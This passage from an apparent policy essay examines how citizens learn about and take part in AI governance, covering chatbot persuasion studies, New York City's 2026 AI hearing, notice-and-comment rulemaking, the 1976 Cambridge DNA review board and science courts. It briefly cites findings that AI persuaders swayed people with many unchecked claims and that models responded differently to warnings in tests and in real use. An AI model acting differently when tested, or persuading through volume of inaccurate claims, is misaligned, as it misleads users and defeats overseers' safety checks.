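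Other evidence is self-reported. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters learn about political parties. Its users tended to agree that they had gained understanding, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. The odds of reporting a larger gain were about 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. The Rutgers survey gives reason to doubt such reports, because daily AI use was associated with more confidence but hardly any more knowledge.

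Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want help with a task. In the conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses, 89.5% of users' requests on political subjects were for information, writing or help working through documents. Many of these requests involved dealing with public institutions. Downs would have expected this, since help with a government form benefits the person who asks for it.

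In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy before and after exchanging messages with a partner who was trying to persuade them. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters moved people by about 8 points out of 100 and the AI systems by about 13. In a fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

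The AI systems' main advantage was apparently volume. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The kinds of persuader that made more checkable claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims.

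People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A citizen's sense of having learned a lot from a conversation about AI risk is therefore little evidence that she is better informed.

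Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the rise of about six points at Harvard faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, less than one point would remain, although the effect of a lecture may well fade differently from that of an exchange of messages.

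The researchers had told these AI systems to persuade, and a chatbot asked for a balanced explanation may behave quite differently. Still, AI safety is an awkward subject to learn from chatbots, because the companies that make the leading ones have a large financial interest in how governments regulate AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could decide which positions their models argue for. Even if no company does this, millions of voters who ask a few models the same question could pick up the same mistake, and their errors would then not cancel out in an election.

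A warning may help people resist persuasion by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the chatbot's specific goal. The researchers conclude that the warning gives people some protection. Ideally it would make people resist false claims more than true ones, since someone who distrusted everything a chatbot said would learn nothing from it.

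## Mandatory hearings and written comments

The law often requires an authority to hold a hearing or accept written comments before it decides. A citizen who has learned something about AI, from a lecture or a chatbot, can use either to tell the government what she thinks. But she might still need 40 hours to follow the safety dispute, and the requirement rarely gives her a new reason to spend them. The people who take part are mostly those who already had a strong interest in the outcome, as Olson's reasoning about small groups with a lot at stake would predict.

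### What each step of a hearing rewards

The authority must first give notice of the hearing, which mainly helps people who already follow its work. New York City's technology office held three online listening sessions about AI in 2023 and publicised them mostly through its own and other agencies' social media, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Public engagement efforts for AI governance* (2024). A technology company can pay someone to watch for such announcements, but a nurse who doesn't follow any city agency online would probably never have heard of the sessions.

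Hearings where people sign up to speak favor those with time to spare. In October 2024 the New York City Council held a hearing on city agencies' use of AI. citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Christopher Leon Johnson on Artificial Intelligence in City Agencies* (2024) shows that a speaker with no listed affiliation began almost two hours into the hearing and spoke for 154 seconds. Anyone who had waited from the start and valued their time at $20 an hour would have given up about $40 worth of time to speak.

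Short statements favor people who arrive with a settled position. At the same hearing, the director of a technology industry group's foundation took 108 seconds to support a bill on disclosing agencies' AI tools and to argue for regulating AI by level of risk (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bryan Lozano, Director of Tech:NYC Foundation* (2024)). A strategist from the New York Civil Liberties Union took 124 seconds to oppose that bill and two others as too weak (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz, Privacy and Technology Strategist* (2024)). Both men read bills as part of their jobs. The speaker without an affiliation asked for more testing and public education, and suggested that AI systems could run for the council.

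Two minutes is enough for about 300 words. A resident who had spent a week studying AI safety would get the same two minutes as someone who had read nothing. In that time she could say that tests may miss a dangerous model, but she could hardly explain why and answer objections.

The authority also keeps a record, which is most useful to people such as a lawyer who wants to challenge the decision or a journalist checking whether a company kept its promises. Other citizens can read it too, but this can take a long time. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* includes a transcript of the council's October 2026 AI hearing that runs to roughly 90,000 words, or about six hours' reading.

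Finally, the authority makes its decision, and it can usually disregard everything it has heard as long as it held the hearing properly. A speaker may still tell officials something they did not know, or convince them that many voters care. But an organisation that can also offer campaign support or threaten a lawsuit has more influence than a well-informed resident.

### New York's hearing on AI

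The hearing of 5 October 2026 was an oversight session on the risks of AI, open to all 51 council members. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* names three former employees of AI companies among the witnesses: Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September; Kokotajlo; and Alex Turner, previously of Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the office of council speaker Julie Menin warned they could face subpoenas. Meta also sent a representative. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

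BetaNYC counts 106 speakers in just over ten hours. Even if every council member spoke, at least 55 other people did too, and the main news reports name only about ten of them. The others included BetaNYC's director. WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026) reports that union leaders also testified. Some of the rest were probably council staff, and some may have been residents speaking for themselves. The hearing gave the public more opportunity to speak than a congressional hearing normally does, since committees of Congress usually hear only invited witnesses.

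Menin asked each company to put a number on the risk of the worst catastrophe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Coxon had told the council he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

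Dwyer had answered a technical question with a value judgement. Her answer is defensible as a rule for a company, since a developer that refuses to accept even a 1% risk doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10%. Legislators have more use for the number, because they must decide how much money and delay to accept to reduce the risk. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. That statement is on the record, so a journalist can ask OpenAI to show the case for its next model. Voters could then learn something about the company's reliability without studying the technology.

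Menin said at a news conference before the hearing that she wanted the council to pass a package of AI bills. The package had ten bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. One would ban the sale or use in the city of certain AI models unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Others would protect whistleblowers and let people sue over some harms. The council had not passed any of them when Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* described them shortly after the hearing.

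One of the bills could do more to encourage learning than the hearing did. Shore News Network reports that a member of the public could receive 25% of the money the city recovered from a company because of their complaint. If a company paid a $25,000 penalty, the person who complained would get $6,250, nearly eight times the $800 cost of 40 hours' study. She would have a selfish reason to learn the city's rules and look for violations, but not to find out whether training can remove unintended goals, because nobody pays for a good answer to that question.

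### The case against required hearings

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, thought officials often used it as a substitute for sharing power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) she ranked eight forms of participation by how much power they gave citizens. The lowest two are manipulation and "therapy", in which officials try to change the citizens instead of the plan. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because citizens can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Public hearings are a form of consultation. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

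Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by power and leaves out knowledge. A panel that studied AI for a year and then gave advice would rank below a neighbourhood committee that could veto a data centre without knowing anything about it. That ordering makes sense for deciding who should bear a risk, but it is less helpful for judging whether a safety test works, because giving a group more power doesn't make its answer more accurate.

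The planning scholars Judith Innes and David Booher argued in *Reframing Public Participation* (2004) that the methods US law requires, chiefly hearings and written comments, do not work. In their view, these methods rarely improve decisions, fail to attract a broad range of people and leave those who do take part feeling that nobody listened. Hearings can even do harm, because a speaker with two or three minutes has a reason to exaggerate, and officials who sit in silence make opponents angrier. Innes and Booher preferred long face-to-face negotiations in which representatives of the affected groups question one another and learn.

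There is good evidence that hearings attract an unrepresentative group of people. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) matched speakers at housing and planning meetings in Massachusetts to voter records. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, to be male and to own their homes, and most opposed new housing. An official who assumed they represented the town would have misread public opinion. A hearing on AI would probably attract different people, perhaps artists who fear for their work, safety campaigners and company staff, but they would also be self-selected.

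The evidence that hearings rarely improve decisions is weaker. Innes and Booher drew mostly on planning and environmental disputes, and nobody can easily observe what an authority would have decided without a hearing. A hearing requirement can also improve a decision before any hearing takes place, if officials drop a bad proposal because they do not want to defend it in public.

Another reply is that a right to be heard has worth even when nobody learns from it. A judge lets a convicted person speak before sentencing, even though the speech rarely changes the sentence, because it would be wrong to punish someone without hearing her. If advanced AI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people have a similar claim to object before a government allows it. They can object without understanding how developers train a model.

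People also seem to value being heard for its own sake. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had fixed it still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who could not comment at all. This result helps defenders of hearings, but it also creates a problem for them, because it means that an authority can make people more content by listening politely and changing nothing, a practice Arnstein criticised. The fairness argument is therefore stronger if speaking gives citizens some real power over the decision, such as grounds for a lawsuit.

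### Nuclear licensing as a precedent

In US nuclear law, the right to a hearing has depended on technical knowledge. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit while withholding a report in which its own safety advisers raised doubts. The following year, partly in response, Congress added a mandatory hearing to section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act.

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, to grant a hearing to anyone who asks for one and whose interests a licence may affect. The commission must also hold a hearing on every application to build a commercial power reactor, even if nobody asks.

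The hearing is uncontested when nobody has won the right to oppose the application. The commissioners use evidence from their staff and the applicant to examine whether the staff reviewed the plans properly. Critics say this delays projects by repeating a review the staff have already finished. Supporters reply that the staff work more carefully when they know they will have to defend the review in public. Few citizens follow these hearings, so the dispute is largely about their effect on officials.

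A contested hearing is more like a trial, in which an opponent can present evidence and appeal. To get one, she first needs standing, meaning an interest of her own that the licence could harm. Living within about 50 miles of a planned power reactor is normally enough. She must also submit at least one admissible "contention", usually within 60 days of the notice. For each contention she has to

- state the specific point of law or fact that she disputes, and why,
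- show that it falls within the scope of the case and could affect the result,
- give the facts or expert opinions that support her, with their sources, and
- identify the parts of the application that she thinks are wrong or incomplete.

If AI licensing worked this way, a resident could not get a hearing by saying that a new model frightened her. She might get one by pointing to the developer's section on safety tests, citing Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models responded differently to warnings in tests and in real use, and explaining why that finding meant the developer's tests could not support the licence.

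These requirements give people much more reason to learn than a two-minute statement does, because no one can take part without studying the application. But they suit people who learn very fast or already know the subject. In practice this favours organisations with lawyers and engineers, which can spread the cost over many members and cases. The admission rules also save everyone else time, because without them a single opponent could delay a project for months by raising one vague worry after another.

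The rules also exclude most questions about values. An opponent generally cannot use a licensing case to challenge the commission's regulations, so she can argue that a reactor fails to meet the safety standard but not that the standard accepts too much risk. A similar system for AI would let a citizen dispute test results, but the agency would already have decided how much danger to tolerate when it wrote its rules.

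How to balance access and speed is still disputed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, including by streamlining its public hearings.

### Notice and comment

When a US federal agency proposes the standard itself, anyone can try to influence it through notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments and may strike down a rule if the agency doesn't. The agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments. It can give a single response to a thousand copies of the same objection, but it may also need to answer a serious new objection that only one person raises.

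This makes study more worthwhile for some people than it is before an election. Suppose that 40 hours' work, worth $800, gives a person's comment a 1 in 10,000 chance of improving an AI rule, and that the improvement would be worth $10 to every American. These figures are invented, but the real chance is plausibly much higher than 1 in 60 million. A selfish commenter can still expect to gain only a tenth of a cent. Someone who cares about 340 million fellow citizens as much as herself can expect to do about $340,000 worth of good. A company that would gain $10 million from the change can expect $1,000, which is also more than the work costs.

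How much good the altruist does by taking part depends on whether she tells the agency something it would not otherwise have heard. A retired engineer who has found a flaw in a testing standard might do so. Most people who had spent a week reading about AI would repeat a point that an organisation had already made in more detail.

### Who comments on AI, and what they cite

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets about AI at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers removed the 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages, since earlier work suggests that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of the removed comments, or 61% of all the comments collected. After the researchers also removed duplicates,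 unreadable files and supplementary documents, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses had sent 709 of these, more than any other group.

The table compares how often each group cited sources, with businesses set at 1 and the length of the comment held constant.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
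| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |

Chance could explain three of the differences from businesses: trade associations' use of research, government bodies' use of legal sources, and universities' use of legal sources.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the claim that companies capture AI regulation through comments alone, by sending agencies large amounts of technical material. This conclusion is reasonable based on the citations in the comments, but a company that describes how its own model works may have nothing to cite. Companies can also lobby officials and testify to Congress. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, so a long list of references could still accompany a bad argument.

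Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own work at least once, and 38 produced more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An official who counted the citations could easily mistake one organisation's view for a consensus. Goldman's warning about experts who merely repeat one another applies here too.

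Leaving out short comments made sense for a study of evidence, but it also removed most of what individuals wrote. Some of the comments came from organised campaigns. For example, an animation artist and the owner of a small animation business used almost the same words to oppose changes to copyright law that AI companies had asked for. Both wrote that their income had suffered. Although they offered no research, they knew something about the effects of AI that a university might not, and they told the agency whose losses they thought should count.

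### Whether comments change rules

Early studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues found little sign that businesses had outsized influence on US rules. Later ones, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. In a survey, 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued data and technical recommendations. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. He thinks agencies often cite comments to protect their rules in court.

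A much larger study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for optimism. It gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with the agencies' responses and final rules. It linked about 18% of comments to a response. Agencies agreed with 25% of those comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They took wording directly from 26% of the comments matched to provisions they added to a rule, and from 11% of those matched to provisions they modified.

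These last two figures overstate the influence of comments because they leave out the provisions that agencies kept unchanged, which outnumbered modified ones by more than six to one. Human reviewers also confirmed only 80% of the borrowed wording they checked, and an agency may use a commenter's phrase for a change it already planned to make. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that agencies never listen. They are also more consistent with Love's finding than they first seem, since a third of the citations he studied did come with a change.

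The question is still open for AI. Many of the proceedings that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments.

### Mass, fake and machine-written comments

Sending a form letter takes a minute and requires no study, which helps organisers produce enormous numbers of comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Spangher and colleagues put the number of comments on the proposal at 25 million, nearly 60% of all the comments they collected from 44 agencies over ten years.

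New York's attorney general investigated and reported in 2021 that millions of the comments were fake, including many that used real people's names without their permission. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes, so the fakes should have mattered less than they would in a vote, and Tran and colleagues cite research that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. But fake comments make it harder for an agency to find the few comments that contain something new, and they make the total useless as a measure of opinion. The commission would have learned more about what Americans wanted from a random-sample poll of a thousand people.

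Chatbots can now word each comment differently, so agencies may find organised campaigns harder to recognise. Chatbots could also help people who have something to say but struggle to write it down. Spangher and colleagues tested how closely comments by language models, the newest of them GPT-5, resembled comments that people had sent about the same proposals. Depending on the model, only about 18% to 30% of its claims matched one made by a real commenter. They looked more closely at GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, and found that 5% of its claims opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's claims. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8% of the model's claims, compared with 5.8% of people's.

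Newer models may write better comments, and a citizen may also get a better one if she tells the chatbot her own story and what she wants changed. If she asks only for a comment on the rule, she will probably send something milder and more general than she would have written herself, and it may leave out information that only she could have given the agency.

A chatbot saves a commenter the work of forming an opinion, so it can increase the number of comments without anyone understanding AI better. Hearings have a similar weakness, because they let citizens speak but don't give them the time or help they need to study first. After a heated hearing on genetic engineering in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to provide that time and help by appointing a board of residents to spend several months studying the subject.

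## Advisory panels with lay members

An advisory panel gives its members a reason to study a question that other citizens can sensibly ignore. Suppose a government appoints nine citizens to advise on AI and does what the majority recommends. If eight of them are each equally likely to vote either way, there is a 27% chance that they split evenly and the ninth decides the result. A voter in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result.

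A selfish member would still have little reason to study for the sake of the policy. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, 40 hours' study would cost her $800 and return about $14. But if she cared about each of 340 million fellow citizens even a millionth as much as about herself, the return would be more than $4,600. Almost anyone who isn't completely selfish should therefore study, unless the government is likely to ignore the panel.

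Members also have personal reasons to do the work, since their colleagues will notice if they haven't read the papers, and others can criticize a report with their names on it. But accountability doesn't always make people think harder. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people weigh evidence more carefully when they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, but tend to adopt the audience's views when they do know them. A panel that reports to a president with a firm position on AI may therefore mostly adopt that position.

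Citizens who are not on the panel have no more reason to study the technical dispute than before, although the views of panel members with no financial interest in the answer may guide them.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The board Cambridge appointed in 1976 had to judge a dispute over the safety of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, had just issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and several of its biologists objected.

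After two hearings, the city council voted 5–4 to ban P3 and P4 experiments for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan decided against a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two sides would compete for the neutral votes. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because the scientists were divided and he doubted he could find any who had not already taken a view.

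He chose nine residents instead. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the city's health commissioner (who chaired the board), an infectious disease specialist, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a neighbourhood committee member, and Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an environmental policy programme at Tufts University. None of them did biological research, but they were hardly typical residents, as at least five had experience of medicine, hospitals or health policy.

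Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses including NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted public control of science. At $20 an hour, each member's time would be worth $1,500, or $13,500 for all nine. At the same rate, having all of Cambridge's roughly 100,000 residents hear the testimony would have cost about $150 million.

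The members could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees, and with Sullivan's approval they could hire scientific consultants. All of them helped decide which issues were still unresolved. The chairman gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the board as a "citizens' court" that wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city.

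Krimsky later wrote that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogies and assumptions, with little data. Some members also doubted that the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold up in an ordinary laboratory, a concern they didn't need to be biologists to raise. A lay panel on AI could similarly ask whether the results of safety tests hold up in real use, since Hsu and Arnesen found that models responded differently to warnings in the two settings.

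The board recommended that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned them into law. Among other things, it required that

- institutions write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff,
- P3 experiments use host organisms that the NIH had certified as meeting a set level of biological containment, meaning that they were unlikely to spread,
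- laboratories test whether their altered organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any had survived inside workers' bodies,
- each institution's safety committee include at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, and
- a new city committee review every proposed experiment and visit the laboratories.

The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than this and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, proposed banning the research altogether. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that after this proposal failed, Vellucci joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations.

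### How well the board did

According to The Harvard Crimson, George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board, and Wald credited it with "sober judgement". Park and Thacher thought the research was more dangerous than the board did, but still concluded that non-experts had shown they could judge experts.

This is good evidence that the members did the work and understood the dispute, but weaker evidence that they reached the right answer. Biologists later came to regard the technique as safe with ordinary precautions, and the NIH relaxed its rules, so Cambridge's extra conditions probably prevented little harm. They also hindered research. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay at seven months. Scheffler reports that the virologist David Baltimore complained that he could not do work in Cambridge that the NIH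 allowed, and that some Harvard biologists had to look for laboratory space elsewhere.

The board's members had no reason to care much about the benefits of the research. This is a fairer criticism than that they lacked evidence, which nobody had in 1976. Their report counted it as a strength that the possible loss of funds and researchers had never been an issue in their deliberations. But delaying research can harm patients as well as careers, and a panel that ignored this could recommend too much caution. An AI panel might make the same mistake if none of its members were waiting for a new medicine.

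Nobody knows how much the board's months of study improved the result. The Harvard Crimson says that the board took its extra conditions from other groups' reports, so perhaps a few officials could have produced something similar in a week. Still, choosing sensibly among experts' proposals may be the most useful thing a lay panel can do, and residents may have accepted the choice more readily from neighbours than from Harvard.

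*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the ordinance made Cambridge friendlier to biotechnology firms, although some had feared it would drive them away. Scheffler gives the example of Biogen, which looked for an American site in 1980. Its managers valued Cambridge for having already settled its dispute over the research, while neighbouring cities might still impose a ban. But they chose Cambridge mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, and Californian firms grew quickly under looser rules. The safest conclusion is that strict, predictable rules didn't stop the industry from growing in Cambridge.

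Biogen's arrival also showed that little of the board's knowledge had spread. A former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened" and that industry was once again approaching "an uninformed population". The city had also accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and the committee that was supposed to enforce it had lost so many members that it could barely function.

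Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) is more positive. It says that public involvement informs residents, and that recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge have been about nuisance and housing, while fear still drives debates in outlying towns. But the department is describing its own work, and its claim that residents "feel protected by the process" suggests trust more than knowledge, and residents who trust the process have even less reason to study the science themselves.

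Cambridge's reputation as a model may be somewhat exaggerated. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of how people recorded the dispute, argues that an oral history collection helped turn Cambridge into a myth of public participation. Krimsky, who served on the board, later wrote a leading history of the controversy, and boards that achieved nothing are less likely to have had a historian among their members.

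### What an AI panel could copy

An AI panel could easily reproduce some of the conditions that helped in Cambridge. The board considered only whether P3 research would endanger public health in the city, and left the wider ethics of genetic engineering to others. An AI panel might similarly consider only whether a particular developer's tests are good enough to justify releasing its next model. Experts on both sides would be willing to testify, as they did before the New York council, and former employees could fill the role that laboratory technicians had in 1976.

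Other conditions would be much harder to reproduce. Cambridge had stopped the disputed research while the board studied it, so the universities had a strong reason to cooperate. AI companies would normally keep working during a review, and four months is long enough for a new model to make part of the evidence out of date. The board also had the NIH's detailed guidelines to start from and could decide where to tighten them. AI has company policies and voluntary commitments, but no comparable federal guidelines.

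A city also has far less power over AI than Cambridge had over laboratories, which it could inspect, fine or close. New York can restrict which models people sell or use in the city, but a company could train a dangerous model in another state, and an escape would not be confined to one city.

### Patients who became experts

Sullivan had to ask his nine residents to study biology, but in the late 1980s people with AIDS and their supporters taught themselves about medical research because they expected to die or to watch their friends die. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how ACT UP activists, few of whom had scientific training, learned enough virology, statistics and drug regulation to argue with the researchers who designed trials.

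The activists also knew things that the researchers didn't. Many trials gave some patients a placebo and forbade participants to take other drugs. Desperate patients shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, so the results were less reliable than they looked. The activists argued that more flexible rules would be kinder to patients and produce better evidence, and some statisticians agreed. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on the committees of the main federally funded network for AIDS trials.

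This shows that people without scientific training can master a technical subject, but a large stake doesn't fully explain why they did. In the earlier example, a selfish voter who was certain that the wrong AI policy would kill her still gained less than a tenth of a cent from 40 hours of study. But a patient could use what she learned to choose her own treatment. If 40 hours of reading raised her chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, and she valued her life at $10 million, the reading was worth $10,000 to her. The activists also belonged to a small, organised group that could disrupt a conference or negotiate with officials, so each member's knowledge was more likely to affect policy.

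People who fear an AI catastrophe can't choose a treatment for themselves, as patients can. Citizens who could use technical knowledge directly, such as artists whose work AI companies copy, are more likely to follow the activists' example, but they will probably learn about copyright before they learn about AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

The activists were self-selected too. Most people with AIDS never studied trial design, and many of those who did were well-educated white men. Epstein describes how the activists who became experts grew apart from the others, who suspected them of thinking like scientists. Some of these experts had pressed for faster drug approval but later asked for longer trials, because early approvals had left doctors unsure which drugs worked.

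### The science court

While the Cambridge board was hearing witnesses, the Ford administration was considering a plan for scientists to act as judges. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed it in 1967 as an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", and journalists renamed it the science court. Mazur (1993), who served on the task force that developed the plan, describes it in *The Science Court*.

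The two sides in a dispute would first list the facts they agreed on and those they disputed. They would then question each other before a panel of judges with scientific training but no involvement in the dispute. The judges would decide which factual claims were right, or report that nobody yet knew. They would leave out questions of policy, so they could say, for example, how many cancers a nuclear power programme would cause, but not how many a country should accept.

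The proposal was nearly tested. About 250 people attended a conference on it in 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter became president within days, and his administration had other priorities. Mazur also blames the proposal's name, which made people think of an authority that could dictate the truth.

Critics had better reasons to object than the name. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in an interview in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), calls the original plan elitist because only scientists would take part, and she doubts that anyone can debate the science apart from its use. She would have scientists argue for opposite sides of a policy, such as a strict or a looser lockdown, with citizens present. A class at the University of Minnesota has tried something similar since 2018.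 Students present both sides of an issue to a jury of local volunteers, according to Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*

Mazur thinks separating facts from policy is easy in practice. He tried it with scientists who disagreed about whether high-voltage power lines damaged health. They had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. When he passed written claims between them, the critics of the lines made theirs more precise, and the other side generally thought the new list much better. In other small trials, the two sides also disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected. Supporters of the idea ran these trials informally, but the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise also agreed more than one might expect about how capable AI would become.

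The factual disputes that remained in Mazur's trials were always ones that existing data couldn't settle. He therefore came to think that the court didn't need judges, and that a referee could help the two sides write down where they disagreed. Such a list would be useful for AI, but legislators would still have to decide what to do about the unsettled claims. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, companies must wait if they have to prove that it is safe, but can carry on if the government has to prove that it is dangerous. Choosing between these rules is a question of values. The Cambridge board could address it because its job was to advise on what the city should do.

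Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A voluntary science court for AI would probably struggle to attract whichever side expected to win in Congress.

### Lay members among experts

Governments more often add one or two lay people to a committee of specialists. US rules require every board that reviews research on human subjects to have at least one member who is not a scientist and one who has no other tie to the institution. One person can fill both roles. The Cambridge ordinance likewise required only one community representative on each university's safety committee.

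A lone lay member may find it hard to disagree with the rest of the panel. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of several lines matched another in length after everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they made only about a quarter as many errors. A lay member of an AI committee would face much harder questions and colleagues who know more than she does, so some deference is reasonable. It becomes a problem when she also defers on how much risk is acceptable, where their expertise gives them no special authority.

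Some non-scientists and outside members of American research ethics boards told Sengupta and Lo (2003) that scientists on the board had treated them disrespectfully. Specialists can struggle on advisory panels too. At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a board advises the government on the clean-up. Kinsella and Tabbutt, in *Evaluating Hanford Public Involvement*, report that both technical specialists and non-specialists on the board often said they had trouble understanding the issues. A specialist in one part of a complicated problem is a novice in the others, but she may find this easier to admit than a lay member would because nobody doubts that she belongs on the board.

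Appointing several lay members and paying for an adviser who answers to them would probably make them less deferential and less isolated. In Cambridge, the scientists who disagreed about the research testified and left before the members deliberated. The AIDS activists sat among scientists, but each belonged to a movement that would notice if they stopped objecting.

### Who sits on today's AI bodies

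The EU's AI Act of 2024 set up two advisory bodies, neither of which reserves a seat for ordinary citizens. The European Commission appoints people with recognised expertise in AI to the advisory forum, drawing them from large and small companies, civil society groups and academia. Some official bodies, such as the EU's fundamental rights agency, also have permanent seats on the forum. The scientific panel consists of experts who must be independent of AI developers, and it can warn regulators about dangerous models.

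The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, all of them researchers, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). A resolution of all 193 member states created the panel, which published its first assessment in July 2026. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts it with a G7 summit at which heads of government met technology executives. The panel draws on many more countries and disciplines than that meeting did, but citizens have no part in writing its assessments.

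In the United States, a 2020 law created the National AI Advisory Committee, with members from universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories. It had no seats for members of the public without relevant expertise. Local bodies come closer to the Cambridge model. In Oakland, California, a nine-member commission appointed by the mayor and council reviews the city's use of surveillance technology, which can include AI. It does not review the safety of the most advanced models.

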